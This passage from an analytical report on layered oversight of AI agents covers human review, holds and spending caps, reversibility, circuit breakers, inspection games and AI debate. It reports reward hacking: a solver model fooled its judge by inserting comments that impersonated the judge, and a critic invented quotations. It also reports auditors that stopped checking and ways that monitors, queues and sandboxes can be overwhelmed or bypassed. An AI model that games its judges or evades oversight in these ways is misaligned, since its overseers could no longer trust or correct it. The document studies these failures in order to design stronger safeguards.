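When barriers are in series, a designer can directly compare improving an existing layer with adding a new one. If the layers fail independently, halving the share of harmful actions that an existing layer misses halves the number that get past all of them. Adding a new layer that catches half of what the others miss has the same effect. The designer can then choose between the two by comparing their expense, the maintenance the new layer would need, and the harmless actions it would wrongly block.

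### The human reviewer as a layer

Someone also has to review the actions that the overseers block. If each review takes a clerk two minutes, the veto rule in the first example creates about 245 eight-hour days of work per million actions, and the majority rule about five. Under the veto, only one in 590 blocked actions is harmful, so a clerk who released everything without looking would nearly always be right.

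A person working with an AI counts as an independent barrier only if they judge as well when the AI is wrong as when it is right. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) assumes this independence for a researcher who spots 80% of hazards and an AI assistant that spots 70%. Both would then miss a hazard 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of the time, so even a mediocre assistant would improve safety.

Experiments suggest that people do not. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. If the researcher in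 the previous example were swayed as much as the very experienced radiologists, the two would miss 0.3 × 0.545, or about 16%, of hazards together instead of 6%. If the researcher were swayed as much as the inexperienced radiologists, they would miss 24%.

The study measured reactions to invented advice with an unusually high error rate, so its percentages will not apply to other work, but other medical studies have found similar results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice helped greatly, while wrong advice pushed accuracy below their unaided level. The AI's explanations do not reliably solve this problem and sometimes increase trust in a wrong answer.

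Reviewers pay less attention when they have too much to review, even when no machine offers an opinion. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask its users by default to approve commands before it ran them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of these prompts. On its own, that figure is weak evidence of fatigue, since most commands are harmless.

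In a direct test that Hyrax, a site for software developers, reported in August 2026, human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. If the two had erred independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through. Anthropic has since made the classifier the default on most of its subscription plans. The company has a commercial interest in agents that run for hours without interruption, but the gap is too wide for that interest to explain.

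People did better in a shorter task. In a preregistered experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who reviewed actions one at a time each faced only seven that went beyond what the agent should have done. Together, they let through 96 of 238 such actions, or 40%. Writing their own rules in advance did not help people. In the initial sample of 94 participants, those who wrote policies blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who reviewed each action.

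Reviewers can also put in effort and still miss defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor signal of when to ask for a second opinion.

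Faster agents will make layered oversight harder. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that nobody can approve each action of an agent that plans and acts over a long task. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that ordinary monitoring will work on agents that act at superhuman speed and scale. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a capable system might deliberately overwhelm its human checkers. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find the oversight duties in the EU's AI Act poorly suited to systems designed to operate largely without people.

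A designer can still get value from a human reviewer by asking for fewer and better judgements. If the person decides before seeing the machine's verdict, its advice can't sway them, but they have to do a full review each time. It also makes sense to show people whole plans instead of single commands. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of the individual prompts. Some of those rejections are surely matters of taste, but they show that people read the plans.

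## Delay, limits and reversibility between a judgement and its effects

Even a careful reviewer will approve some harmful actions, so a designer should also limit how much damage a wrong approval can do. In late 2025 an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters. It lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish, as Gardhouse and colleagues recount. The losses were limited because the agent only ran a vending machine, and the same poor judgement would be far more dangerous in a bank's payment system.

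A buffer is a delay, a limit or a means of reversal placed between a judgement and its lasting effect. The bank might hold a payment for six hours, cap what an agent can spend, or keep the ability to undo the agent's actions. Buffers can work even when every overseer has wrongly approved an action, but most help only if somebody discovers the mistake in time.

### How long to hold an action

Suppose the bank takes two hours on average to detect a harmful payment, and that a payment still undetected is as likely to come to light in the next hour as in any other. Detection times then follow an exponential distribution, and the share still undetected after h hours is e^(−h/2). If nobody can ever detect a share u of harmful payments, then

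share that gets through = u + (1 − u) × e^(−h/2).

| Length of hold | All harms detectable | 2% undetectable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 36.8% | 38.1% |
| 6 hours | 5.0% | 6.9% |
| 12 hours | 0.25% | 2.2% |
| 24 hours | 0.0006% | 2.0% |

If every harm is detectable, doubling the hold from six hours to twelve cuts losses twentyfold. If 2% are undetectable, it cuts losses only threefold, and another twelve hours barely reduces them further. The bank would then do better to add a layer that can detect the remaining 2% than to extend the hold. The results also depend heavily on the average detection time. If the average is really four hours, a six-hour hold lets through 22% of detectable harms.

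Some software developers use such holds. Their programs rely on packages written by strangers, and attackers sometimes slip malicious code into a new version, so these developers wait a few days before installing one. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that William Woodruff examined ten such attacks and found that in eight of them the malicious version was available for less than a week. A seven-day wait would have stopped those eight, and a fourteen-day wait would have stopped all but one of the ten. If detection times were exponentially distributed, doubling a wait that stops 80% of attacks would stop 96%, but ten cases are too few to test this.

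A hold works only if somebody can discover the problem before the hold ends. *Dependency cooldowns* describes an attack in August 2025, when attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular set of programming tools. The package registry removed them within about five hours, but automated systems had already installed them, and thousands of developers lost passwords and keys. Waiting a day before installing would have protected any one of those developers. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that if everybody waited and attacks came to light only after installation, the discovery would come a day later. It argues instead for a queue that applies to everyone, which gives security companies time to examine a package before anybody can install it.

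The bank faces the same problem if it relies on customers to notice missing money, because no money is missing during the hold. The bank should therefore tell the customer about a payment when the hold begins.

### Limits on spending and speed

A cap on the rate of spending gives a simple bound:

loss ≤ rate cap × time until somebody stops the agent.

If an agent can pay out at most $10,000 an hour and the bank takes two hours on average to detect and stop a fraud, the average loss is at most $20,000. If that time is exponentially distributed, about 5% of frauds last more than six hours and could cost over $60,000.

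Caps and holds work well together. Suppose the bank also holds each payment for six hours and cancels all waiting payments when it discovers the fraud. The average loss then falls to $20,000 × e^(−3), or about $1,000. But if 2% of frauds go undetected until a monthly audit, the average rises to about $144,000, nearly all of it from that 2%. A total limit of $100,000, which a person must renew, lowers the average to about $3,000.

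Limits should apply to the combined total for all agents, because fifty agents with separate limits of $10,000 an hour could pay out $500,000 an hour. Limits also work better against some harms than others. Limiting how many customer records an agent can read reduces the damage from a leak, but a single leaked administrator password may be enough to cause a disaster.

Staged release limits the harm a new version of an agent can do by giving it only a small share of the work at first. If the new version harms somebody in one task out of 1,000, a trial of 3,000 tasks has about a 95% chance of producing at least one harm. The trial would cause three harms on average, compared with 1,000 if the agent started with a million tasks. The trial will miss a fault that appears only at the end of the year, or a model that behaves well only while it is on trial.

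### What it takes to undo an action

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) lists three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly. Somebody must have a full record of that state, whoever is undoing the action must already have the authority to write it back, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. An audit log may meet the first requirement without meeting the others. Deleting a message does not undo the disclosure if someone has already read it.

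Waghmare and Sufi sort agents' actions into five classes by how hard they are to undo. The lowest includes actions that change nothing, such as reading a file. Above it come actions that the agent's side can reverse exactly, then those it can reverse apart from some limited difference that the owner accepts. The highest class covers disclosure to outsiders and any action that the classifier does not recognise. Of 536 tools that agents can use, 203 fell outside the lowest class, and 115 of those (57%) were in the highest. When one of the researchers reviewed 148 of these draft labels with AI help, he agreed with 75 and rated 67 as harder to undo, so the draft labels may well understate how hard these actions are to undo.

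Undoing an action can also cause new harm. If an agent edits a file and a colleague then adds a paragraph, restoring the saved copy erases the colleague's work. Waghmare and Sufi found that merging the versions preserved later edits to a separate paragraph, but overlapping edits needed a person's decision. In a database, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row someone else had since added. The loss was easy to miss because the database then looked as it had before the agent acted.

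*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously and keep a memory, found that rollback was the rarest capability in the systems it covered, and that rollback of outside effects, such as payments, was rarer still. Most of the systems did not record which decisions relied on which stored facts, so if a fact is later found to be false, there is no list of the decisions that need repair.

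An undo function usually has a limit. *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for AI assistants, stores the reverse of each reversible action in memory. When the memory fills up, the oldest actions become permanent. If the memory has room for 10,000 actions, each one can be undone for ten hours when the agent takes 1,000 actions an hour, but for only six minutes when it takes 100,000. An attacker could make a harmful action permanent by following it with thousands of harmless ones. A cap on the rate of actions would guard against this, as would a rule that no action becomes permanent until a set time has passed.

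### Isolation and operating margins

Isolation keeps an agent's mistakes away from important systems. Tomašev and colleagues would separate their proposed market of AI agents from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data through vetted gateways, and a person would check their code, payments and messages before these took effect outside the market. There would also be barriers inside the market. For example, an agent that runs code could not directly call one that reads data, because the request would have to pass through a slower, monitored gateway.

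Complete isolation would protect best, but it would remove most of the reason for having the agents. Tomašev and colleagues call this the "leakage problem". The market is valuable because it can affect the real world, and every channel for doing so could also let something dangerous out. They suggest a partly open sandbox in which designers define and monitor each channel, beginning with narrow uses that are easy to control. A bank can follow this advice by first letting its agent pay only suppliers it has paid before. This keeps much of the agent's value while blocking the easiest way for a thief to steal money.

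Isolation also takes continual work. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because somebody has to configure it for each new capability. A single wrong setting let Claude models reach the internet in the incidents of summer 2026.

An operating margin keeps a system well away from the conditions in which it would fail. Pilots, for example, avoid flying close to a stall, in which the wings suddenly lose much of their lift. With a good margin, a gust or a faulty speed reading does not have to cause an accident.

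Spare reviewer time is one of the most useful margins in AI oversight. Suppose a bank clerk reviews payments that arrive at random, and review times are exponentially distributed with an average of two minutes. If the clerk is busy for a fraction b of the day, waiting and review together take an average of 2 / (1 − b) minutes per payment. That is ten minutes if the clerk is busy 80% of the time, 40 minutes at 95%, and more than three hours at 99%. If the bank releases unreviewed payments when their hold ends, an attacker can get a fraudulent payment through by flooding the queue. Cancelling unreviewed payments is safer, but it lets the attacker block honest ones.

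### Circuit breakers for AI agents

A circuit breaker slows or stops activity automatically when some measure of danger passes a threshold. Tomašev and colleagues suggest triggers for their market, including a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources, or agents creating new tools unusually fast.

The response would depend on how serious the problem was. At first, the breaker might make transactions more expensive or limit how often particular agents can make requests. In the worst case, it would pause all but essential market activity. A halt would automatically send the problem for analysis, and full activity would resume only after somebody had identified the cause and, if necessary, contained it. If the halt proves unnecessary, a safe restart procedure should let the agents continue. Tomašev and colleagues also want a way to track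 work that an agent has delegated, since stopping one agent does little if the agents working for it continue.

The proposal does not set the thresholds, and nobody has tested it at scale. It also needs a rule about who may restart the market, because one person or program with that power could overrule every alarm. A sensible rule would let any one overseer trigger a halt but require two to end it.

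### What happened in stock markets

American stock exchanges adopted circuit breakers in 1988, after the Dow Jones index fell by more than 20% in a single day. The current rules halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, for another 15 minutes at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20% (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*). The breakers halted trading only once before 2020, then four times in ten days at the start of the pandemic.

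China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% move and for the rest of the day after 7%. The authorities dropped it after it closed the market on two of its first four trading days. Kim, Suardi and Zhao found in *Unintended consequences of market wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts failed to stabilise the market and contributed to volatility.

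One possible reason is the "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell before a halt and so help to cause it. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models investors who fear being stuck with their shares while the market is closed. As prices approach the threshold for a halt, they sell harder and prices swing more widely. Data on American stock futures from 2013 to 2020 broadly matched the model. Even with this effect, a circuit breaker in the model could leave investors better or worse off overall.

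Other evidence is mixed. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) found that more studies of stock markets supported the magnet effect than not, while studies of futures mostly failed to find it. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) examined limits on the prices of individual shares between 2000 and 2011 and found instead that trading calmed down before prices reached the limit. In *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, the World Federation of Exchanges reports that traders held back just before the American halts of March 2020 and that selling pressure eased afterwards. The federation represents the exchanges that run the breakers, but its finding is not unusual. The effect of a breaker is hard to establish because nobody can observe the same market on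 the same day without one.

AI agents might rush as well if their training rewards finishing tasks and they can tell that a halt is near. Slowing an agent gradually gives it less reason to rush than stopping it suddenly, which favours the graded responses that Tomašev and colleagues propose. Hui Chen, one of the model's creators, also advises setting thresholds wide enough to allow normal swings and looking for direct signs of disorder instead of relying on price alone. The bank should likewise expect a surge of payments on payday and look at who is receiving the money as well as how much is going out.

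### When delay does harm

A bank that holds every payment for six hours will lose customers to one that sends payments immediately. The delay is part of the safety tax, but the bank can avoid most of it by holding only large payments to new recipients. If these make up one payment in 1,000, the average delay across all payments is about 22 seconds.

In an emergency, waiting may be more dangerous than acting. *On dependency cooldowns* (2025) objects that developers who wait to install new software also wait for urgent security fixes, leaving a known flaw open to attack. The bank should be able to freeze an account or withdraw an agent's permissions immediately, since it can usually reverse these actions later. A software update is harder to exempt from the delay because it could be a repair or an attack. Attackers will label their own updates urgent if that is enough to avoid the delay, so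 a fast route should require other evidence, such as confirmation from the package's maintainers through a separate channel.

Attackers can also trip a breaker on purpose, either to block a rival's business or to cause so many false alarms that staff turn the breaker off. Sifat and Mohamad cite research on large Chinese investors who pushed shares up to their daily price limit and sold them the next day, and on suspicious trading near the thresholds in France. A breaker that first restricts the agents causing the disturbance gives an attacker less power than one that halts everything, as long as the attacker cannot easily frame somebody else's agent. Tomašev and colleagues' requirement that agents put down deposits could also make repeated sabotage expensive.

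### How buffers wear away

A buffer looks wasteful when nobody has needed it for a year. If thieves attempt one detectable fraud a year against the bank, and its six-hour hold lets 5% of attempts through, the bank will lose money about once every 20 years. If a manager cuts the hold to two hours, losses will come about once every three years. But customers will notice the faster service immediately, and the first year has a 63% chance of passing without a loss. The manager may well conclude that the cut was safe and make another.

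Rasmussen (1997) described this kind of drift in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, after decades of studying industrial accidents. Managers push to lower costs and workers look for easier ways to do their jobs, so an organisation tends to move towards the limit of what is safe. Defence in depth can make the drift harder to see, because breaching one safeguard has no visible effect while the others hold. The danger of one person's shortcut also depends on the shortcuts others take. Before the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, the people in charge of cargo, passengers, schedules and the ship itself were each trying to save money or time, and none could easily see the combined risk.

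Rasmussen's evidence comes mostly from organisations that had accidents, so it cannot show how many others drifted and recovered. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduced the drift in a simulation, but only after building in the pressures he thought caused it. His account still fits what often happens to approval steps. New users of Claude Code let it work without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is reasonable for work that users can undo, but interrupting the agent cannot reverse a payment that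 has already left the bank.

Adding margin may not solve the problem, because people tend to use it up, as when drivers with better brakes drive faster. Rasmussen recommended showing people the limits of safe operation and letting them practise working near those limits. The bank can do this and still keep alarm levels secret, as Tomašev and colleagues advise, by showing the limits to its staff and hiding them from its agents. It can also record how much of the hold remained when each fraud came to light. Anyone who proposes a shorter hold can then see which of those frauds it would have let through.

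## Incentives that make honest checking stable

Checking weakens over time. An overseer that has found nothing wrong for a year has little reason to keep looking hard, and once it stops, the agent it watches has less reason to behave. A designer can try to set the rewards so that neither side gains by slacking. Safety would then be an equilibrium in which honest work is the agent's best strategy given how the overseer checks, and honest checking is the overseer's best strategy given how the agent works.

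In 1968 the economist Gary Becker argued that offenders weigh what they gain from a crime against the chance and severity of punishment. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to language models. In the paper, a model has an incentive to do something if training makes it more likely to do it. This definition doesn't assume that the model thinks about its rewards.

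### The inspection game

Suppose a bank's payments agent can follow the rules or break them, and an inspector can check its work or not. The agent gains g from an undetected violation and loses L if caught. The inspector loses c by checking and a larger amount, D, by missing a violation. Checking always reveals a violation in time to prevent the damage.

| | Inspector looks | Inspector doesn't look |
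|---|---|---|
| Agent complies | agent 0, inspector −c | agent 0, inspector 0 |
| Agent violates | agent −L, inspector −c | agent +g, inspector −D |

No cell of this table is stable, because one side can always gain by switching. If the inspector never checks, the agent gains by cheating. If the agent always cheats, the inspector gains by checking, and the agent then gains by behaving. Once the agent behaves, checking wastes money, so the inspector stops. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random, each with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between its two options.

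If the inspector looks with probability q, a violation earns the agent (1 − q)g − qL on average, while complying earns 0. If the agent violates with probability v, not looking costs the inspector vD on average, while looking costs c. Setting each pair equal gives

inspection probability q = g / (g + L), violation probability v = c / D.

With g = 1, L = 9, c = 1 and D = 50, the inspector looks at 10% of tasks and the agent breaks the rules in 2%.

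Each side's behaviour depends on the other side's payoffs, so a higher penalty reduces inspections rather than violations. If the bank raises the penalty L from 9 to 99, inspections fall to 1% and violations stay at 2%. Missed violations rise slightly, from 1.8% of tasks to 1.98%, and the inspector still loses 1 per task on average. George Tsebelis published a similar analysis in 1990 under the title *Penalty has no impact on crime*.

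To reduce violations, the bank has to change the inspector's payoffs. Halving the cost of looking halves the violation rate to 1%. The bank can also plant violations. If it plants one in 1% of tasks and pays the inspector slightly more than 100 for each discovery, looking is worthwhile even when the agent never cheats. The inspector then looks every time and the agent complies, but the bank has to pay for all those inspections.

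### What happened when two models played a similar game

Agarwal and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder, a small coding model with 7 billion parameters. One copy, the solver, wrote a program or declined to answer. The other, the auditor, read the program and either wrote a test meant to expose a bug or declined. Training updated the solver and then the auditor in each of 80 rounds.

The researchers scored the outcomes roughly as follows: 1 for a correct program, 0.5 for a caught mistake, 0.1 for declining, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a missed mistake. A controller used these scores to choose the two models' rewards for the next round from eight options. On problems kept out of training, wrong programs fell from 61.9% to 28.6% of all responses. They ended at about 60% under two sets of fixed rewards and at 62% when the solver trained without an auditor.

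Under one of the fixed sets, the auditor was declining to test 99.7% of the time partway through training. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to checking earning less reward as correct programs became more common, as in the inspection game. But about 60% of responses to held-out problems were still wrong at the end of training, so the auditor had nearly stopped testing while there were still many errors to find.

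Much of the solver's success under changing rewards came from declining to answer. On a separate set of 400 programming problems, it gave wrong answers to 57%, compared with 84% under simple fixed rewards, but it also solved fewer problems. It mostly declined problems it would have gotten wrong. When the researchers forced it to answer everything, it failed on 99% of those it would have declined, compared with 85% of all problems. The auditor's training seems to have mattered less by the end, because the final solver scored 0.213 with the final auditor and 0.176 with an untrained one. Each figure comes from a single training run of a model far weaker than today's best.

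The same paper derives the equilibrium formula and adds a term for auditors who are penalized when they find nothing. If the auditor bears an additional penalty F for each such inspection, the violation rate becomes (c + F)/(D + F). In the bank's example, an F of 5 raises violations from 2% to 10.9%, so punishing inspectors for fruitless searches can greatly increase violations.

Even so, Agarwal and colleagues judge their method by what the models learned to do. The equilibrium is generally not a stable attractor, so training may not bring the models back to it after a small departure. There may also be no model weights that produce the right probabilities. The controller instead adjusts the rewards as the models change. This is meant to keep the pair near honest work with few audits, which isn't an equilibrium.

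### Committing to inspections in advance

An inspector in this game cannot credibly promise to keep inspecting once the agent complies. A bank can solve this problem if a program selects tasks for inspection at random and nobody can cancel an inspection. If the program selects 11% of tasks, a violation earns the agent 0.89 × 1 − 0.11 × 9 = −0.1 on average, so complying is better. Violations stop, and the bank pays 0.11 per task instead of losing 1. Heavier penalties now help as well, because raising the penalty L from 9 to 99 lets the bank deter violations equally well by inspecting only 1.1% of tasks.

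In a Stackelberg game, one side commits first and the other responds. In a Stackelberg security game, a defender with limited resources commits to a random pattern of protection, and an attacker observes the pattern before choosing a target. Los Angeles International Airport, the US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshals Service have used these security games to schedule patrols and allocate staff. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes using them for AI oversight.

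A small example shows why checks should be random. A thief can tamper with a payment of $8 million or one of $2 million, and the bank's clerk has time to check only one. If the clerk always checks the larger, the thief takes $2 million. If the clerk checks the larger with 80% probability and the smaller with 20%, the thief can expect $1.6 million from either payment (0.2 × 8 or 0.8 × 2). No other odds leave the thief with less. The bank can publish these odds as long as it keeps each day's choice secret.

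Kim and colleagues suggest three uses. A developer could audit the human ratings that train a model, since attackers can shift the model's behaviour by corrupting 1% to 5% of them. An evaluator could divide scarce reviewers among fields such as medicine and coding, and a company could decide which model to trust with which task. The paper reports no experiments, and success at airports may not carry over. An airport has a known list of terminals, but a general-purpose model can fail in ways nobody has listed, and the designer has to estimate what each failure is worth to an attacker. Kim and colleagues also assume that attackers see the whole policy. They accept that real attackers rarely do, but defend the assumption as cautious because a policy that works against a fully informed attacker should also work against a less informed one.

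Agarwal and colleagues outline a similar commitment for AI auditors. A judge reviews every answer the auditor flags and a random share of the rest, chosen after both models have acted, so the auditor cannot hide all the solver's mistakes by staying silent. The judge still has to be reasonably accurate. If it rules against 80% of the bank agent's violations but also 20% of its honest work, the agent gains less by being honest, and the inspection rate needed to deter violations rises from 10% to about 16%.

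### An agent that can ask for oversight

Nobody can inspect every step of a fast agent, so it would help if the agent asked for a check when it needed one. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models the agent's choice of whether to ask. At each step, an existing AI system proposes an action. The agent controlling that system chooses to "play" or "ask", and at the same moment a human chooses to "trust" or "oversee". The human can replace the action or shut the system down only if the agent asks and the human oversees. Otherwise the action goes ahead.

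Their main theorem requires closely aligned payoffs. Each side's long-run value must split into two parts:

agent's value = shared value + a part that only the human's choices affect,

human's value = shared value + a part that only the agent's choices affect.

The theorem also assumes that the human's separate part doesn't fall when the agent asks less often. Under these conditions, if the agent gains by switching from asking to playing at some step, the human cannot lose. The switch cannot affect the agent's separate part, so any gain must come from the shared value. The human receives that gain too, and by assumption loses nothing elsewhere.

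In the other theorem, both sides receive the same reward, with penalties for unsafe actions, for asking and for overseeing. If at least one pair of strategies avoids every unsafe action, then the safe pair that needs the least oversight is an equilibrium among safe strategies, meaning that neither side can reduce the penalties for asking and overseeing by changing its strategy alone without giving up safety.

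The guarantee weakens quickly when payoffs differ. If each side's reward differs from a shared reward by at most κ (kappa) per step, a switch that benefits the agent can leave the human worse off by up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ (gamma) is the weight each side gives to the next step relative to the present one. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 40. For comparison, in Overman and Bayati's test, where an agent crosses a grid, the penalty for stepping in lava is 50.

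Identical payoffs do not guarantee a good outcome either. An example is a single step where the proposed action is certainly unsafe, with that penalty of 50 and the grid's deductions of 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. Both sides receive the amount shown.

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | −50 | −50.1 |
| Agent asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

It is an equilibrium for the agent to ask and the human to oversee, but it is also one for the agent to play and the human to trust. Asking gains nothing and loses 0.1 if the human never oversees, and the same is true of overseeing if the agent never asks. The agent gains by asking only if the human oversees more than 0.2% of the time. Training that starts with both sides choosing roughly at random will therefore tend towards the good equilibrium of asking and overseeing, but both sides could get stuck in the bad one if the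 human has almost stopped overseeing.

In the experiments, the players reached the good outcome. In the grid experiment, violations fell to zero even though the human could only substitute a random safe move. Overman and Bayati then trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model on office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. One copy acted as the agent and asked for oversight at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones. The other played the human, so the result is little evidence of whether a tired person would keep checking.

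This design scores zero on the measure of peer oversight because neither player can stop an unsafe action alone. Overman and Bayati deliberately ruled out forced intervention to study why an agent might defer voluntarily. A bank should add an override that works without the agent's consent.

### Debate between AI systems

An overseer may also be unable to tell whether the work it inspects is right. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed helping the overseer by adding a second AI system that has a reason to expose mistakes. In debate, one of the seven techniques that Dung and Mai compared, the two systems argue before a human judge. One system's win is the other's loss, but neither has to defend a falsehood, because both may give the same answer.

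Irving and colleagues' debate proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They hoped that, if this is true, both debating systems would tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every equilibrium, and that training would find such an equilibrium and stay near it. They left these hopes for experiments to test.

A debate can be much shorter than the full argument because it follows only the disputed part. Suppose one system states how many prime numbers there are below a million and must also give the count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one half is wrong too. The opponent says which, and that half is split in the same way. After about 20 halvings they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, a judge limited to quick calculations could settle any problem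 in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time.

In a first test, an honest player and a liar revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier that saw nothing else. The classifier identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time from six random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when the players chose the six pixels and the liar had to name a false digit in advance.

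### When honesty wins, and at what cost

The 2018 theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. With realistic limits, an honest debater can lose. For example, a quick test can show that the product of two very large primes is not prime, but no known fast method on an ordinary computer finds its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that the number is prime, divide the possible factors into ten ranges and say that none contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which to attack. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and it has also appeared in experiments.

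In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates in which the honest side wins with a limited computing budget, but the debaters must write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. For a large program, that would mean documenting how and why every part works.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form of debate meant to avoid writing everything out. A prover breaks its claim into smaller ones, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The process repeats on that claim until a human judges a small one. The prover's reward grows with the estimate's distance from the truth, but only if the prover names the right direction. If one of ten claims is false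 and neither side knows which, the estimator can give each a 10% chance of being false. The prover cannot find a large error in those estimates, so it gets little reward for obfuscation.

An honest prover can win if it can answer every smaller question and its argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each smaller claim has at most a small chance e of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρe of being wrong, for some modest number ρ (here unrelated to error correlation). A conclusion drawn from the majority of many studies may be stable, while a long argument that fails if any step is wrong is much less so. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard as erring on the side of safety.

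They show that the estimator needs effort comparable to the prover's, but their bound on that effort includes some large factors. With q smaller claims per round, one factor is 2³𐞥, which is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. The bound also grows as the square of the precision required. With ρ = 4 and five levels of argument, the precision needed for the equilibrium result contributes another factor of about 17 million. These are upper limits, and a real estimator might need far less.

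The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper contained an error in its definition of stability, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on proofs of this kind. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and joined as co-authors on the corrected version of July 2026.

Debate may require relatively little human time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove in *Debate is efficient with your time* that a judge needs to inspect only a tiny part of a well-designed debate. For a calculation that a circuit of a million logic gates could perform, the judge needs to inspect only about 23 bits. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) removes the opponent and studies how a single AI system could prove its answers to a judge.

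### What debating models learned to do

In the most informative training experiment so far, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. Trained alone, the solver learned to fool the judge. Among other tricks, it inserted comments posing as the judge, and by 60% of the way through training it impersonated others in this way almost every time.

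The researchers then also trained the same model to play a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge stayed about as reliable as before, and the solver's accuracy no longer declined. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% when the researchers used the correct answers as the reward, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the lowest and highest figures.

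The 2018 proposal was intended to produce honest debaters, but the critic learned to attack nearly every solution, even when instructed to confirm correct ones, because attacks were rewarded. Without a word limit, it won almost every case by writing at length. Against a weakened judge, it invented quotations. Letting the solver reply in a further round helped the judge resist this. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will learn to fool the judge unless designers restrict them. Debate made the solver more accurate here without making both players honest, and the test used mathematics, which has clear right answers that many questions in oversight lack.

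Debate helps human judges too, though less than one might expect from the theory. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is not far above chance, although about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic, which made the task harder than usual. Hearing from one adviser did not improve accuracy. Groups that weighted their members' votes did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

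Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the drop could be due to chance. Larger groups of AI judges brought no significant gain. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that AI judges mostly erred by endorsing wrong answers, the kind of error that would let a fraud through at a bank. Such endorsements made up at least 70% of errors in 14 of 20 comparisons.

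Debaters may also learn to exploit human weaknesses. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tests rhetoric meant to trigger known biases in human judges. The study kept only debates where this rhetoric had already swayed an AI judge, so it can reveal a weakness but not how often debaters would exploit it in ordinary debates. In every version the judge has the final say, so a bank that uses debate still needs a way to block or reverse the verdict.

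### Where equilibrium guarantees stop

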